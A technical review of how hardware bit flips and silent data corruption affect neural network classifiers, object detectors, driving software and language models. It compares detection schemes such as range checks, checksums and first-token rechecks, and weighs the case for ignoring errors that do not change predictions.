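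The faults that the sums miss cause 1.4% of the wrong predictions, though Turco and colleagues describe them as 1.4% of critical faults. In a typical set of 2,000 test pictures, 645 of the flipped weights changed the class of at least one picture, and the sums revealed only 17% of these weights. The two shares probably differ because flipping the top exponent bit makes the network misclassify most pictures, so a small number of faults causes nearly all the wrong predictions. Hundreds of other flips each affect only a few pictures and escape the check.

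A second phase looks for these. If the two highest logits are close together, the program runs a few test pictures whose fault-free classes it knows. A different answer on any of them reveals a fault. Turco and colleagues choose the test pictures one at a time, always taking the one that exposes the most faults not yet covered:

| Test pictures | Wrong predictions caught | Dangerous faults found |
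|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.53% | 17.22% |
| 1 | 99.11% | 51.32% |
| 5 | 99.62% | 86.75% |
| 21 | 99.67% | 92.50% |

The margin fell below the threshold in about 5.5% of runs, with or without a fault. A low margin is therefore not evidence of faulty hardware, only a sign that a fault could easily cause this picture to be misclassified. The test pictures detect the fault, because the wrong weight is still in memory when they run. They would miss a transient error in a multiplier, which would be gone before they ran, so Mahmoud and colleagues rerun the original picture instead.

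Each test picture adds about 5.5% to the average work. Five add 28%, and 21 add 116%, which is more than running every picture twice. Running every picture twice would not find a corrupted weight, but there are ways to find one that take less computation. At 30 pictures a second, running all 21 test pictures once a minute would add only 1.2%, but the network could give wrong answers for up to a minute.

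### Matching the check to the bit

Zheng and colleagues combine several checks in SAVE, a system for GPUs whose memory suffers many bit flips, such as those in satellites. They analyse the network beforehand and sort the bits of each value into three groups. Flipping a robust bit changes the result too little to matter, so SAVE leaves these bits unchecked. Flipping a ranging bit pushes the value outside its possible range. For example, if a layer's outputs must lie between 0.1405 and 0.4926, the first eight bits of every float32 output are the same, so a range check can detect a flip in any of them. The remaining bits form the vulnerable group, in which flips can be detected only by repeating the calculation.

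SAVE keeps values with many vulnerable bits in a small region of memory protected against bit flips, about 5 to 6 megabytes on the Nvidia Orin chip. Running the whole computation there would be more than 1,000 times slower. For vulnerable bits elsewhere, the main processor repeats the calculation while the GPU continues. The main processor also compares the GPU's weights with a clean copy, which exposes any corrupted weight, even one that no test picture would reveal. After an error, the GPU restarts from the affected layer.

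The system preserved accuracy with about 4,000 flipped bits and increased running time by less than 9%. It assumes that registers and caches are free of errors and treats whatever is written to the protected memory as correct, so it would not detect a wrong result written there by a multiplier.

### Comparing coverage and cost

Chen and colleagues compiled figures for Ranger and six other methods in 2020:

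| Method | Class-changing errors covered | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Three runs with a majority vote | 100% | 200% |
| Duplicating fragile feature maps | about 60% | 30% |
| Range checks with alarms | 99.5% | 74.48% |
| A trained model that corrects errors | 66.95% | 0.95% |
| Bounded activation functions such as tanh | 31.54% | 0% |
| Checksums on convolutions | 29.98% | under 8% |
| Ranger | 97.05% | 0.53% |

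The figures come from different networks and different kinds of fault, so small differences between them mean little, and two of the large differences are doubtful. The 74.48% overhead for range checks comes from the group's reimplementation, because Li and colleagues had not published an overhead. Comparing a value with two limits takes about as much arithmetic as clipping it, so most of that overhead must come from how the program handles the checks or their alarms.

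The low coverage of checksums is estimated from the share of injected faults that hit convolutional layers. Mahmoud and colleagues say convolutions make up 90% to 97% of a typical network's computation. If faults occur in proportion to computation, checksums on convolutions would cover far more than 30% of faults.

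## Object detectors and language models, whose output is not one class

Comparing the top-ranked class with that of the fault-free run only works if the output is a single class. An object detector returns a list of objects, and a language model returns text. A hardware error can change only part of such an output, so researchers have to decide which changes count as failures.

### When a detected object counts as changed

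For each object it finds, a detector returns a box around the object, a class and a confidence score. A hardware error can make it miss an object, invent one, give one the wrong label or shift its box. Shifted boxes need a threshold, because even a fault-free box rarely fits its object perfectly. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If an error moves a box 100 pixels wide sideways by d pixels, then

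IoU = (100 − d) / (100 + d)

At the common overlap threshold of 0.5, a box 100 pixels wide still counts as correct if it has moved sideways by up to 33 pixels, a third of its width. If it moves further, it counts as both a missed object and a false detection. A shift within the limit could still matter to a car passing close to a cyclist.

*Hardware faults that matter* (Qutub, Geissler and colleagues, 2022) defines a test for whether an error has corrupted the detector's output for a whole picture. They match the detected objects to the labelled ones, count the missed and the false objects, and treat the picture as corrupted if either count differs from that of the fault-free run. They count runs that produce infinity or NaN separately, because software can detect those. Developers who care more about where an object is than what it is can relax the test to ignore class labels.

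The test compares only counts, so some changes cancel out. If an error makes the detector lose one pedestrian and find another that it had missed, both counts stay the same.

### What one flipped bit does to a picture

Qutub and colleagues flipped single bits in the convolutional layers of three detectors that used float32. Flips in activations corrupted 0.4% to 1.8% of the pictures, and flips in weights corrupted 1.5% to 4.2%. These rates are not much higher than those for classifiers, but the damage to a corrupted picture was usually severe. The averages for flips in activations were:

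| Detector | Pictures | False objects added | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | COCO (everyday scenes) | 333 | 42.2% |
| YOLOv3 | KITTI (street scenes) | 36 | 41.3% |
| RetinaNet | COCO | 33 | 16.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | COCO | 0 | 25.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | KITTI | 0 | 33.3% |

Few of the false objects came from only a changed label or only a shifted box, so the exact overlap threshold probably matters little for these results. A detector also outputs more values than a classifier, which gives an error more chances to change the result. *Using Convolutional Neural Networks for fault analysis and alleviation in accelerator systems* (Sraw and Deepak, 2021) reports that injecting 16 errors into an FPGA accelerator changed about 70% of a YOLO detector's results and 35% of a ResNet classifier's.

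Developers usually score detectors by average precision, which pools the detected objects from all pictures and ranks them by confidence. A few pictures full of confident false objects can lower this score sharply. With one flipped weight bit per inference, YOLOv3's average precision on KITTI fell from 89.4% to 34.4%, although only a few per cent of the pictures were corrupted. Average precision can also understate errors that affect a small share of pictures. With flips in activations, Faster R-CNN's score on KITTI fell by less than 0.1 points, yet 0.7% of the pictures lost about a third of their correct detections.

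### From a bad frame to a bad manoeuvre

A self-driving car's software tracks detected objects from frame to frame, combines the camera with other sensors, and smooths the steering and braking commands before the car acts on them. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) measured how much of the harm from faults these steps prevent. They ran Nvidia's DriveAV software in a driving simulator and injected 2,400 random faults into GPU instructions, one per drive. They counted a hazard if the car came within a metre of an obstacle ahead or left its lane.

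About 1.9% of the faults silently changed the steering, throttle or braking commands, and none of these caused a hazard. Another 7.35% crashed or hung the software, and Jha and colleagues expect backup systems to handle those failures. They say there were no hazards partly because the software replaces a wrong command within a fraction of a second. Most moments of driving also leave some room for error.

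No hazards occurred in 2,400 drives, but the true probability per fault could still be as high as 0.13%. Only about 46 faults changed a command, so up to 6.5% of such changes could be hazardous.

A single error can cause a crash if it comes at the wrong moment. Jha and colleagues used a statistical model to pick 561 combinations of fault and moment for Apollo, Baidu's driving software, and 460 of them caused hazards. The 460 were concentrated in 68 of 7,200 moments. In one example, another car cut in and reduced the spare stopping distance from 20 metres to 2, and raising the throttle setting from 0.2 to 0.6 at that point caused an accident. The chosen faults set a module's output, such as the throttle, to a harmful value, so the 82% hazard rate is not the probability that a flipped bit causes a hazard.

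Tracking and smoothing help less against persistent errors. Qutub and colleagues held one bit of YOLOv3 at 1 throughout a 126-frame video. They counted a ghost object if it appeared in at least 10 of 15 frames, about half a second of video. Such ghosts appeared for 1.8% of faults in activations and 3% of faults in weights. If the stuck bit was the top exponent bit of a weight, the probability of such a ghost was 96%, and the ghosts covered more than 81% of the picture on average. A tracker that confirms an object after several frames would confirm these ghosts too.

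In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested persistent errors in OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system. They flipped two bits in its network's weights, an error that ordinary ECC cannot correct, and ran the system in a simulator. Randomly placed flips caused no accidents, but they hit only sign bits. Flipping a sign bit cannot increase a weight's magnitude, so the test gives little evidence about random flips in exponent bits. When the researchers searched for the most harmful bits and flipped them at dangerous moments, 24.5% of 400 drives ended in a forward collision and 61% in a side collision.

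The harm an error does also depends on which part of the software it hits. In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) ran driving software on an embedded Nvidia computer connected to a simulator and flipped bits in different modules. Errors in perception did the least harm and errors in control the most, because control acts directly on the vehicle. In a separate test, they dropped camera frames at random. The car completed 97% of its overtaking attempts with 1% of frames missing, but only 55% with 10% missing. When following another vehicle, it still succeeded 94% of the time with 10% missing.

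A study of hardware faults in a self-driving car needs a criterion for failure over the whole drive, such as a collision, a lane departure or an unfinished manoeuvre. *AVFI* (2019) also measures the time between a fault and the traffic violation it causes, which shows how much time a safety system would have to react.

### Tokens, wording and answers

A language model generates text one token at a time, and each step is a classification over its whole vocabulary, which has 50,257 entries in GPT-2 and 151,936 in Qwen3. An error changes the token only if it gives another token the highest logit. The chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so one changed token can change the rest of the text even if no further hardware errors occur.

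A hardware error can change a language model's wording without changing its answer. If the fault-free output for a sum is "The total is 12", an error that produces "The sum is 12" leaves the answer intact, while one that produces "The total is 14" makes it wrong. A test that compares tokens flags both. A score based on shared words, such as the ROUGE-1 score *ReaLM* uses for summaries, doesn't separate them either, because each shares three of its four words with the original. For arithmetic problems, *ReaLM* instead checks whether the answer is correct. A maths solution can reach the same number by a different route, and a program can differ in every line and still pass its tests.

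Wrong answers also differ in how easily a reader notices them. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, flipped bits in the stored weights of several models and sorted the corrupted answers into four kinds:

- garbled tokens
- text that drifts into another language
- fluent text with faulty reasoning
- answers that stop too early

At high error rates the output was mostly garbled, which is easy to notice, while at low rates it was mostly fluent text with faulty reasoning. The models may have made some of those reasoning errors without any bit flips, because at the lowest rate tested, one flip per trillion bits, most runs of a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights would contain no flip.

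### One flip at three stages of an answer

Huang and colleagues tested Phi, DeepSeek and Gemma, three models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters, and judged only their answers. Of the 13 tasks, nine are multiple choice and four require a maths solution or a program. Each trial flipped one bit at a random place in the model, with ten trials per question for each setting. The models used float16 and always output the most probable token.

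The flip hit either an activation or a weight. An activation error affects the model directly for only one step, while a weight error stays for the rest of the answer. The flip came at one of three stages:

1. While the model read the prompt and stored the context that later steps consult.
2. While it produced the first token of the answer.
3. While it produced a randomly chosen later token.

The table gives the average loss of accuracy across the three models, in percentage points, for two multiple-choice tasks (BoolQ and ARC), one maths task (GSM8K) and one programming task (HumanEval):

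| Task | Fault-free accuracy | Error in | Prompt | First token | Later token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 83.7% | Activation | 0.9 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| BoolQ | 83.7% | Weight | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| ARC | 76.3% | Activation | 0.6 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| ARC | 76.3% | Weight | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K | 61.2% | Activation | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K | 61.2% | Weight | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| HumanEval | 42.4% | Activation | 2.3 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
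| HumanEval | 42.4% | Weight | 4.2 | 5.0 | 0.6 |

The largest average losses in the study were 4.25 points on multiple choice and 5.01 on written answers. Individual models lost more, up to 4.65 points for Phi on BoolQ and 5.31 for Gemma on HumanEval.

On multiple-choice tasks the first token is the answer, so later errors cannot change it. An activation error while the model generates that token does the most harm because it acts directly on the answer. A weight error at the same step does less harm because the model is processing only the last token of the prompt and has already stored the rest of the context. In written answers, weight errors do more harm than activation errors because the wrong weight is used to compute every later token.

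Small differences between these figures mean little. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so one percentage point is fewer than two problems. The HumanEval losses from flips at later tokens are probably too low. Huang and colleagues allowed up to 512 tokens per answer, so some flips may have come after a short program was already complete.

To see which later tokens matter, researchers injected 100 errors at every fourth step, from the 4th to the 64th, of Phi's answer to one GSM8K problem. Phi still gave the right answer almost every time for most steps, but errors at two of them lowered its accuracy by up to 10 points. The researchers saw similar decisive steps in other problems and suspect that these steps produce numbers used in the calculation, rather than words like "the".

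Huang and colleagues also tried two flips in the same weight, since ECC corrects most single flips in stored weights. Phi's average accuracy over the 13 tasks was about 65.5% without faults, 63.97% with one flip and 61.92% with two. The second flip more than doubled the loss, though they call the reduction slight. Flips in the stored context lowered accuracy less, by 0.23 points in DeepSeek and 0.78 in Phi on ARC.

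### What accuracy leaves out

As with classifiers, a fall in accuracy understates how many answers changed. Suppose some errors make the model choose at random between BoolQ's two possible answers. About 12.6% of the runs would have to end in a random choice to lower accuracy from 83.7% to 79.5%. Half of those choices would differ from the fault-free answer, so 6.3% of the answers would have changed, while accuracy fell by only 4.2 percentage points.

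The gap can be wider on tasks the model does badly, where many changes replace one wrong answer with another. Huang and colleagues warn that noise dominates their results on the two multilingual tasks, where the models often do little better than guessing.

Accuracy also treats all wrong answers alike. Gibberish and a plausible wrong number count the same, though only the wrong number is likely to fool anyone. After a hardware error, DeepSeek sometimes switched from English to Chinese, which lowers accuracy only if the answer is also wrong. A garbled paragraph before a correct answer doesn't lower accuracy, but it is still a failure for a chatbot.

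### Generating the first token twice

Because the first token is so sensitive, Huang and colleagues propose checking only that token. After the model produces it, the program processes the last prompt token again, using the stored context, and compares the two results. If they differ, it restarts the run. The check ignores errors that leave the token unchanged, much as comparing two predicted classes does for a classifier.

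The method identified 82.2% of the harmful trials and increased the time to the first token by 3.37%. Most of the errors it missed had corrupted the stored context, which both attempts used, so both produced the same wrong token. The test covered only activation errors in the first two stages. A wrong weight would also usually affect both attempts, and the method does not check tokens after the first. It therefore suits multiple-choice answers better than long texts, where a wrong digit in the 40th token can be as harmful as an error in the first.

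Huang and colleagues' other main proposal is to apply checksums only to matrix multiplications whose output is no wider than their input, such as the last projections of the attention and feed-forward parts, where errors did the most harm. This prevented between 80.04% and 90.31% of the accuracy loss on four tasks, while protecting only 31% to 32% of the matrix arithmetic. The accuracy regained doesn't show how many changed answers got through. The saving is estimated from the number of operations. Huang and colleagues note that much of a language model's running time is spent waiting for memory, so the saving in running time may differ.

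Longer prompts also helped. With errors in the first token, Phi's accuracy on ARC was 78.46% with no solved examples in its prompt and 81.76% with ten.

### Faults in GPU instructions

In January 2026, Chai and colleagues used a much stricter criterion, counting a run as silently corrupted if even one token differed from the fault-free output. They also counted crashes, which can happen when a bit flip in a GPU instruction's register corrupts a memory address. Huang and colleagues could not observe crashes in the same way because they changed only activations and weights.

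Across six models with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters, one flipped bit caused a crash or a changed token in 21.7% of runs, and eight flipped bits did so in 85.6%. These two figures fit together well. If each of eight flips independently had a 21.7% chance of disturbing the run, the total would be

1 − (1 − 0.217)^8 = 85.9%

With more flips, crashes rose much faster than silent corruptions, probably because a crash ends a run before it can output wrong text. Chai and colleagues also traced 200 silent corruptions to their causes. Wrong numbers caused 89% of them and wrong addresses the other 11%. In one case, the GPU calculated a correct value but wrote it to the wrong place in memory. Flipping activations and weights doesn't reproduce this kind of error.

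The 21.7% includes crashes, which a user would notice, and texts that differ by one harmless word, so it doesn't contradict the losses of a few points that Huang and colleagues found.

Flips also affected some tasks more than others. On GSM8K, some models still gave a correct result in about 60% of runs with eight flips. On WikiText-2, where the score depends on how well the model predicts a passage of text, GPT-2's success rate fell from 68.6% to below 10%. Chai and colleagues conclude that language modelling and long texts are more vulnerable than reasoning. The way success was measured may explain part of this, because a model can reach the right answer to a maths problem through many different texts, while any change in its predictions for a passage affects the score. They also used only one sample per task, so the differences may come from the samples rather than the tasks.

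### When the model picks tokens at random

Chatbots often draw each token at random according to its probability instead of always choosing the most probable one. Two fault-free runs on the same prompt can then give different texts, so there is no single fault-free output to compare a faulty run with. Huang and colleagues switched off random sampling for this reason, and they recommend their first-token check mainly for models that run without it.

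Researchers can make sampled runs comparable by reusing the same random numbers. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.69 and "no" 0.31, and the program picks "yes" whenever a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.69. If the number is 0.70, it picks "no". A small error that raises the probability of "yes" to 0.72 changes the token to "yes". A program that always chose the most probable token would pick "yes" in both cases. With sampling, even a wide margin between the probabilities doesn't guarantee that the token stays the same, because any change in them can move the boundary past the random number.

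Without shared random numbers, a single wrong answer can't be attributed to a hardware error, and the error's effect can be detected only by averaging over many runs. If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time and a flipped bit in a weight lowers this to 65%, detecting the difference reliably would take well over a thousand runs with the flip and as many without it.

Switching off random sampling doesn't always make a language model's text repeatable, because rounding differences can decide between two tokens with nearly equal logits, just as they can between two classes. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) studies how the software that runs a model affects reproducibility. Rounding differences could also cause false alarms in the first-token check, because its first attempt processes the whole prompt at once and its second processes only one token.

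## The argument for ignoring the other errors, premise by premise

The case for detecting only class-changing errors has four premises:

1. The system uses only the predicted class.
2. An error that leaves the class unchanged has no later effects.
3. Catching every error costs much more than catching only the class-changing ones.
4. A detector can pick out the class-changing errors before the system acts on the prediction.

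If all four premises hold, an engineer can safely ignore benign errors. But "ignoring" an error can mean letting the prediction stand or keeping no record of the error. The premises support letting the prediction stand much better than they support keeping no record.

### Needless stops

The argument is older than neural-network chips. Processor designers often protect a memory or queue with parity bits, which reveal that a bit has flipped but not which one. The processor cannot repair the value, so it stops the program. Sometimes the value would never have affected the result, for instance if no later instruction reads it. Designers call such an alarm a false detected error.

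Suppose 100 bits flip in a queue, and 30 of the flips would corrupt a program's output. Without parity checking, 30 outputs are wrong. Parity checking prevents these errors but stops the processor 100 times, 70 of them needlessly. In the early 2000s, designers proposed that the processor instead mark the value as possibly wrong, let the program continue, and stop only if the value could affect the output. Ideally, this reduces the number of stops from 100 to 30.

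This case is stronger for neural networks, because a much smaller share of errors changes the predicted class. If one error in 100 does, a system that stops at every error makes 99 needless stops for each wrong answer it prevents.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when ECC on Nvidia's Ampere GPUs finds an error it cannot correct, the GPU aborts every running program and stays unusable until someone resets it, which can take up to 20 minutes on cloud systems. This happens even if the two flipped bits are the lowest mantissa bits of a weight and would almost certainly have left every prediction unchanged. In a car, a needless emergency stop could cause a crash. Reacting to a benign error can therefore do more harm than the error itself, which is the best reason to ignore it.

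### Alarms that depend on the confidence score

A classifier trained on ten kinds of object assigns every picture to one of them, even a picture of something else, so some systems add an alarm for unfamiliar inputs. *ProGIP* (Joshi, So and colleagues) studied how soft errors affect two such alarms, ODIN and Mahalanobis, on three networks that classify CIFAR-10 pictures.

Both alarms process each picture in three passes. An ordinary forward pass gives the class. A backward pass computes how each pixel affects a confidence score, and the program alters the pixels slightly to widen the gap between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar pictures. A second forward pass, on the altered picture, gives the final score. If that score is below a threshold, the program treats the picture as unfamiliar.

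With ODIN and a ResNet classifier, the average score was only slightly higher for familiar pictures (0.10104) than for unfamiliar ones (0.10082). An error in the second forward pass could push the score close to 1, and the program then accepted an unfamiliar picture as familiar.

Joshi and colleagues injected 3.6 million errors, each flipping one random bit in the output of one layer. Among the runs that would have been right without the error, 0.263% ended with a wrong class and 0.350% with a wrong verdict from the alarm. About 82% of the wrong verdicts came from errors in the backward pass or the second forward pass. The program has already computed the class by then, so those errors cannot change it, and a test that compares only classes would count them all as benign.

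The two percentages understate how often an error changes the class. An error could produce a wrong class only if it occurred in the first pass on a familiar picture, as a sixth of the injections did. The class changed in about 1.3% of those injections.

A defender of the argument can reply that the alarm's verdict is part of the outcome. Joshi and colleagues built a detector on that basis, which checks the size of the gradient (the result of the backward pass) and the final score. It caught 97.7% of the errors that changed either the class or the verdict, and added 0.84% to the running time. The argument holds if it refers to "everything that later software uses" instead of "the predicted class".

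Knowing which outputs later software uses is harder. An engineer who tests a classifier on its own may not know that another team's program also reads the confidence score. Some uses come much later. Joshi and colleagues note that operators can collect the pictures flagged as unfamiliar and train the next version of the network on them, so a wrong verdict today could affect that training set.

### The same wrong weight on the next picture

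The premise that a benign error has no later effects is mostly true for short-lived activations but much less safe for stored weights. Jiao and colleagues concentrated on weights for this reason.

Suppose a flipped weight has a 0.3% chance of changing the class of each picture, independently of the others. The chance that it changes at least one of 1,000 pictures is

1 − (1 − 0.003)^1000 = 95%

At 30 pictures a second, 1,000 pictures take 33 seconds. An error that was benign for the first picture would then very probably cause a wrong answer within a minute.

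But the chances are unlikely to be independent, because every picture passes through the same wrong weight. If the flip made the weight enormous, it probably disturbs most pictures. If it changed the lowest mantissa bit, it probably disturbs none. Very different patterns can have the same average of 0.3%:

| Pattern | Chance of a wrong answer in 1,000 pictures | Average number of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
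| Every flip changes 0.3% of pictures at random | 95% | 3 |
| One flip in 100 changes 30% of pictures, the rest none | 1% | 3 |
| Three flips in 1,000 change every picture, the rest none | 0.3% | 3 |

Most fault-injection studies report only the average failure rate. Jiao and colleagues used a new random fault and a new input in each of a million runs, so their results cannot show how failures cluster for any single bit flip.

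Other evidence suggests that harmful errors are strongly clustered. Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, flipped weight bits one at a time in 19 image classifiers. Every classifier had at least one weight where a single bit flip destroyed more than 90% of the classifier's accuracy. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which a network lost no more than 5% of its accuracy despite random errors in 2,600 of its 2.5 million weights.

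The results of Turco and colleagues for ResNet-20 allow a rough check. Each of their 4,160 weight flips changed about 2.2% of predictions on average. If a flip's effects on different pictures were independent, practically every flip would have changed the prediction for at least one of the 2,000 test pictures, but only 645 flips, or about 16%, did. A flip that left the prediction for one particular picture unchanged still had about a one-in-seven chance of changing the prediction for another picture in the set. One unchanged prediction is therefore weak evidence that a wrong weight is safe.

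A car's camera may also show the same truck in 50 consecutive frames, and a bit flip in a weight that makes the network classify the truck as a bird in one frame will probably do so in many of the others. In a recommendation model, a wrong value in an embedding table has no effect until a request reads its row, and may then affect every request that does.

The usual reply is to protect stored weights separately, with ECC, periodic reloads or, as Zheng and colleagues do, comparison with a clean copy over an otherwise idle connection. These methods work well, but they target any wrong weight, whether or not it has changed a class, so using them means no longer ignoring benign errors in the weights.

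### Benign errors from defective chips

A benign error may also be the first sign of a defective chip. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate that about 5,000 in every million chips in Google's data centres have manufacturing defects that factory tests missed, whereas the industry expects 100 to 500. About 1,000 per million silently corrupt data, ranging from 318 to 1,857 across 11 hardware platforms. Meta (2025) gives a similar figure, about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for soft errors in the past, but doesn't state the time period for either figure.

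Defective chips produce wrong outputs repeatedly. In Google's tests, known defective processors had a median rate of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours (820,000 FIT), or one every 1,220 hours. For AI accelerators running training jobs, the median was one every 1,090 hours. The limit for soft errors in a self-driving car's chip is 10 FIT, though the comparison is loose because a wrong output in a test doesn't necessarily change the predicted class.

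Suppose one in 100 of a defective accelerator's wrong outputs changes the predicted class. An operator who notices only changed classes would wait more than 12 years on average for the first sign of the defect, compared with about six weeks for an operator who records every wrong output.

Google's experience supports keeping such records. On one widely used server platform, a few days of testing before deployment found 12% of the defective machines, and later testing found another 29%. Engineers found 49% by following up known warning signals and suspicious events, and checks in users' own software found the remaining 10%. Some of these signals aren't numerical errors, so the 49% doesn't measure how much a log of benign errors would add. Google's help page for cloud customers, *Silent Data Corruption*, recommends investigating all crashes and errors promptly, partly to get bad hardware out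 of service.

A defender can answer that the program that checks each prediction doesn't also have to find defective chips, because separate tools can do that. Meta has three. Fleetscanner tests every machine once every 45 to 60 days, during maintenance. Ripple runs tests lasting milliseconds to seconds alongside normal work and covers all the machines within days. Hardware Sentinel analyses software exceptions for signs of a faulty processor core, without running tests, and Meta says it outperforms the testing methods by 41%.

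Testing is a good answer for a company with the necessary tools, but it misses some defects. Whether an error appears can depend on the data, voltage and temperature, and some chips fail only after months of use. When Google sent selected chips back to their manufacturers, the manufacturers could not reproduce the problem in 36% of cases. Logging a benign error that has already been detected takes almost no work and does not require stopping or repeating anything.

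Joshi and colleagues point out that engineers can also use the number of recorded soft errors to adjust a chip's voltage and clock speed. Before any predicted class changes, an increase in benign errors could show that the voltage is too low.

### Safe faults and latent faults

The road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 does not require detection of safe faults, which it defines as faults that do not significantly increase the probability of violating a safety goal, such as not hitting pedestrians. A defect in a circuit that the car never uses is an example. This supports ignoring an error only if it is benign in all the situations the car may meet, so unchanged classes on one set of images do not show that a stuck bit in a weight is safe.

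The standard also covers faults that are dangerous only in combination with others. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, a chip maker's glossary, defines a latent fault as a fault of this kind that no safety mechanism detects and the driver does not notice within a set time.

An error can leave every prediction unchanged and still remove some of the network's protection against later errors. If the circuit that performs a range check breaks and reports every value as normal, no prediction changes, so the error is benign by the usual test. But the check will miss the next enormous activation. Similarly, one flipped bit in a word of ECC memory changes no prediction, but ECC could not correct a second flip in the same word.

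Engineers cannot find such faults by comparing predicted classes. They have to test the safety mechanisms directly, for example by feeding the range check a value that should trigger it, and they have to make the system rewrite ECC memory regularly.

### Where the savings come from

Full duplication is expensive, so it is easy to conclude that catching every error must be expensive too. But the cost of protection has two parts. Let k be the work of checking one inference, a the number of alarms per inference, and r the work of responding to an alarm, with k and r measured in inferences. Then

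extra work per inference = k + a × r

Running every inference twice gives k = 1, while a simple range check might have k = 0.01. If one inference in a million raises an alarm and the program responds by repeating it, then a × r is 0.000001, which is negligible compared with either value of k. Ignoring benign errors only reduces a, so it saves almost no computation. The range check takes less computation than running everything twice because it does less checking.

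Actual error counts lead to the same conclusion. Lockwood, in *Silent data corruption*, reports that Meta found six silent corruptions while training a model on 16,000 GPUs for 54 days, or one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. Meta surely missed some, but even if errors of all kinds were a thousand times as frequent, repeating a ten-second request after each one would add less than one part in a million to the work.

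The result changes if an alarm stops the hardware. At 30 inferences a second, a 20-minute reset loses 36,000 inferences. With one alarm per million inferences, the resets add 3.6% overhead, more than the range check. If 99% of those alarms are for benign errors, ignoring them cuts the overhead from resets to 0.036%. Repeating the inference instead of resetting may be better, but the operator may not have that choice on hardware that always stops, such as the GPUs Lin and colleagues tested.

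Very high error rates are another exception. Zheng and colleagues cite an estimate of 16 million bit flips a day for one satellite, or about 185 a second. If all of them affected memory the network was using, an inference lasting 25 milliseconds would have an average of between four and five flips. A program that restarted after every flip would hardly ever finish. Chips that engineers deliberately run at low voltage can have the same problem.

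Checking for every error can also add little overhead, as with checksums on large matrix products. On the GPUs that Lin and colleagues tested, ECC corrects harmless flips as well as harmful ones and takes up only 6.25% of the memory. ServeTheHome's *Google Ironwood TPU Swings for Reasoning Model Leadership at Hot Chips 2025* (2025) reports that Google's Ironwood chip has built-in functions that check its arithmetic while it works, but doesn't report how much of the arithmetic they cover or how much overhead they add.

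How engineers implement a check can matter more than which errors it targets. Joshi and colleagues compared their detector with a version of Ranger that only raises alarms. Both look for abnormally large values, and they caught similar shares of the harmful errors, 97.7% for the detector and 98.4% for the Ranger version. But the detector added 0.84% to the running time, while the Ranger version added 135% because it used slow software hooks to examine the output of every activation layer in both directions. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that optimised code would narrow the gap.

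### Telling errors apart without the right answer

While a network is running, nobody knows which class it would have predicted without a fault. The closest available check is to run the network twice and compare the classes, but this can miss an error caused by a wrong weight that both runs use. Safety engineers would call this a common cause failure, which Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* defines as the failure of two or more elements from a single event or root cause.

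Detectors that need less computation rely on signs such as enormous values or a narrow margin, so their coverage depends on which errors the hardware produces. In the experiments by Joshi and colleagues, random flips were spread evenly over the 32 bits of each number, and flips in the top exponent bit caused 92% of the failures. Their detector caught nearly all of these, but only 76% of the failures caused by other bits, including none of those caused by mantissa bits.

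Real defects may produce fewer of the easy cases. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated permanent defects in the logic gates of an Nvidia data-centre GPU. They ran 63 small test programs, which took more than three million hours of simulator time, and found about 25,000 cases in which a defect silently corrupted the output. The 600 million wrong values in those outputs had the following form:

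| Wrong value | Share |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50.68% |
| Infinity or NaN | 1.01% |
| Other | 48.31% |

Single flipped bits accounted for less than 40% of the other values, and the exponent bits were the least likely to be wrong, whereas random injection makes every bit equally likely to flip. A wrong zero would also pass almost any range check, because most layers normally produce zeros or values on both sides of zero.

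These figures suggest that coverage measured with random bit flips may be too high for a defective chip, but they do not show that range checks fail in practice. Tung and colleagues counted wrong values, and a few defects in control circuits caused many of them, often spoiling 20% to 75% of the output of one of the GPU's processing units. The output memory initially contained zeros, so a result that the GPU failed to write also counted as zero, whereas in a working network the memory might hold old data. The test programs were simple arithmetic, with no classes to change. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues also found that zeros harmed an object detector less than random values did.

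Changes to the network can also hide the signs of a harmful error. ReAct, a method for recognising unfamiliar inputs, caps large activations near the end of the network. When Joshi and colleagues added it to ODIN, their detector caught only about 46% of the harmful errors, because the cap had removed the enormous values but not all their effects. An engineer who added ReAct without repeating the injection tests would not have known that the detector was missing more than half of these errors. Adding a check just before the cap raised the detection rate to about 98%.

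The warning must also arrive in time. On the GPUs that Lin and colleagues studied, about 10 milliseconds pass between the detection of an uncorrectable error and the forced stop, and programs can keep using the wrong data until then. That may be long enough for a fast classifier to deliver its answer.

A defender can reply that a detector does not have to be perfect. If class-changing errors occur at 100 FIT and a detector catches 97% of them, 3 FIT remain, which is within the 10 FIT limit for a car's chip. This reply is sound if the detector catches 97% of the class-changing errors that actually occur. If it caught only 76%, 24 FIT would remain, which is over the limit.

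The third and fourth premises are therefore in tension. Reliably detecting whether an error has changed the class takes a second run, and the methods that use less computation are less reliable. A checksum avoids this problem for matrix products because it tests whether the product is correct, without predicting the effect on the class.

### When an attacker chooses the bit

Everything so far assumes that errors occur by accident. An attacker who can choose which bits to flip will pick the harmful ones, however rare they are, so the average over random flips no longer describes the risk.

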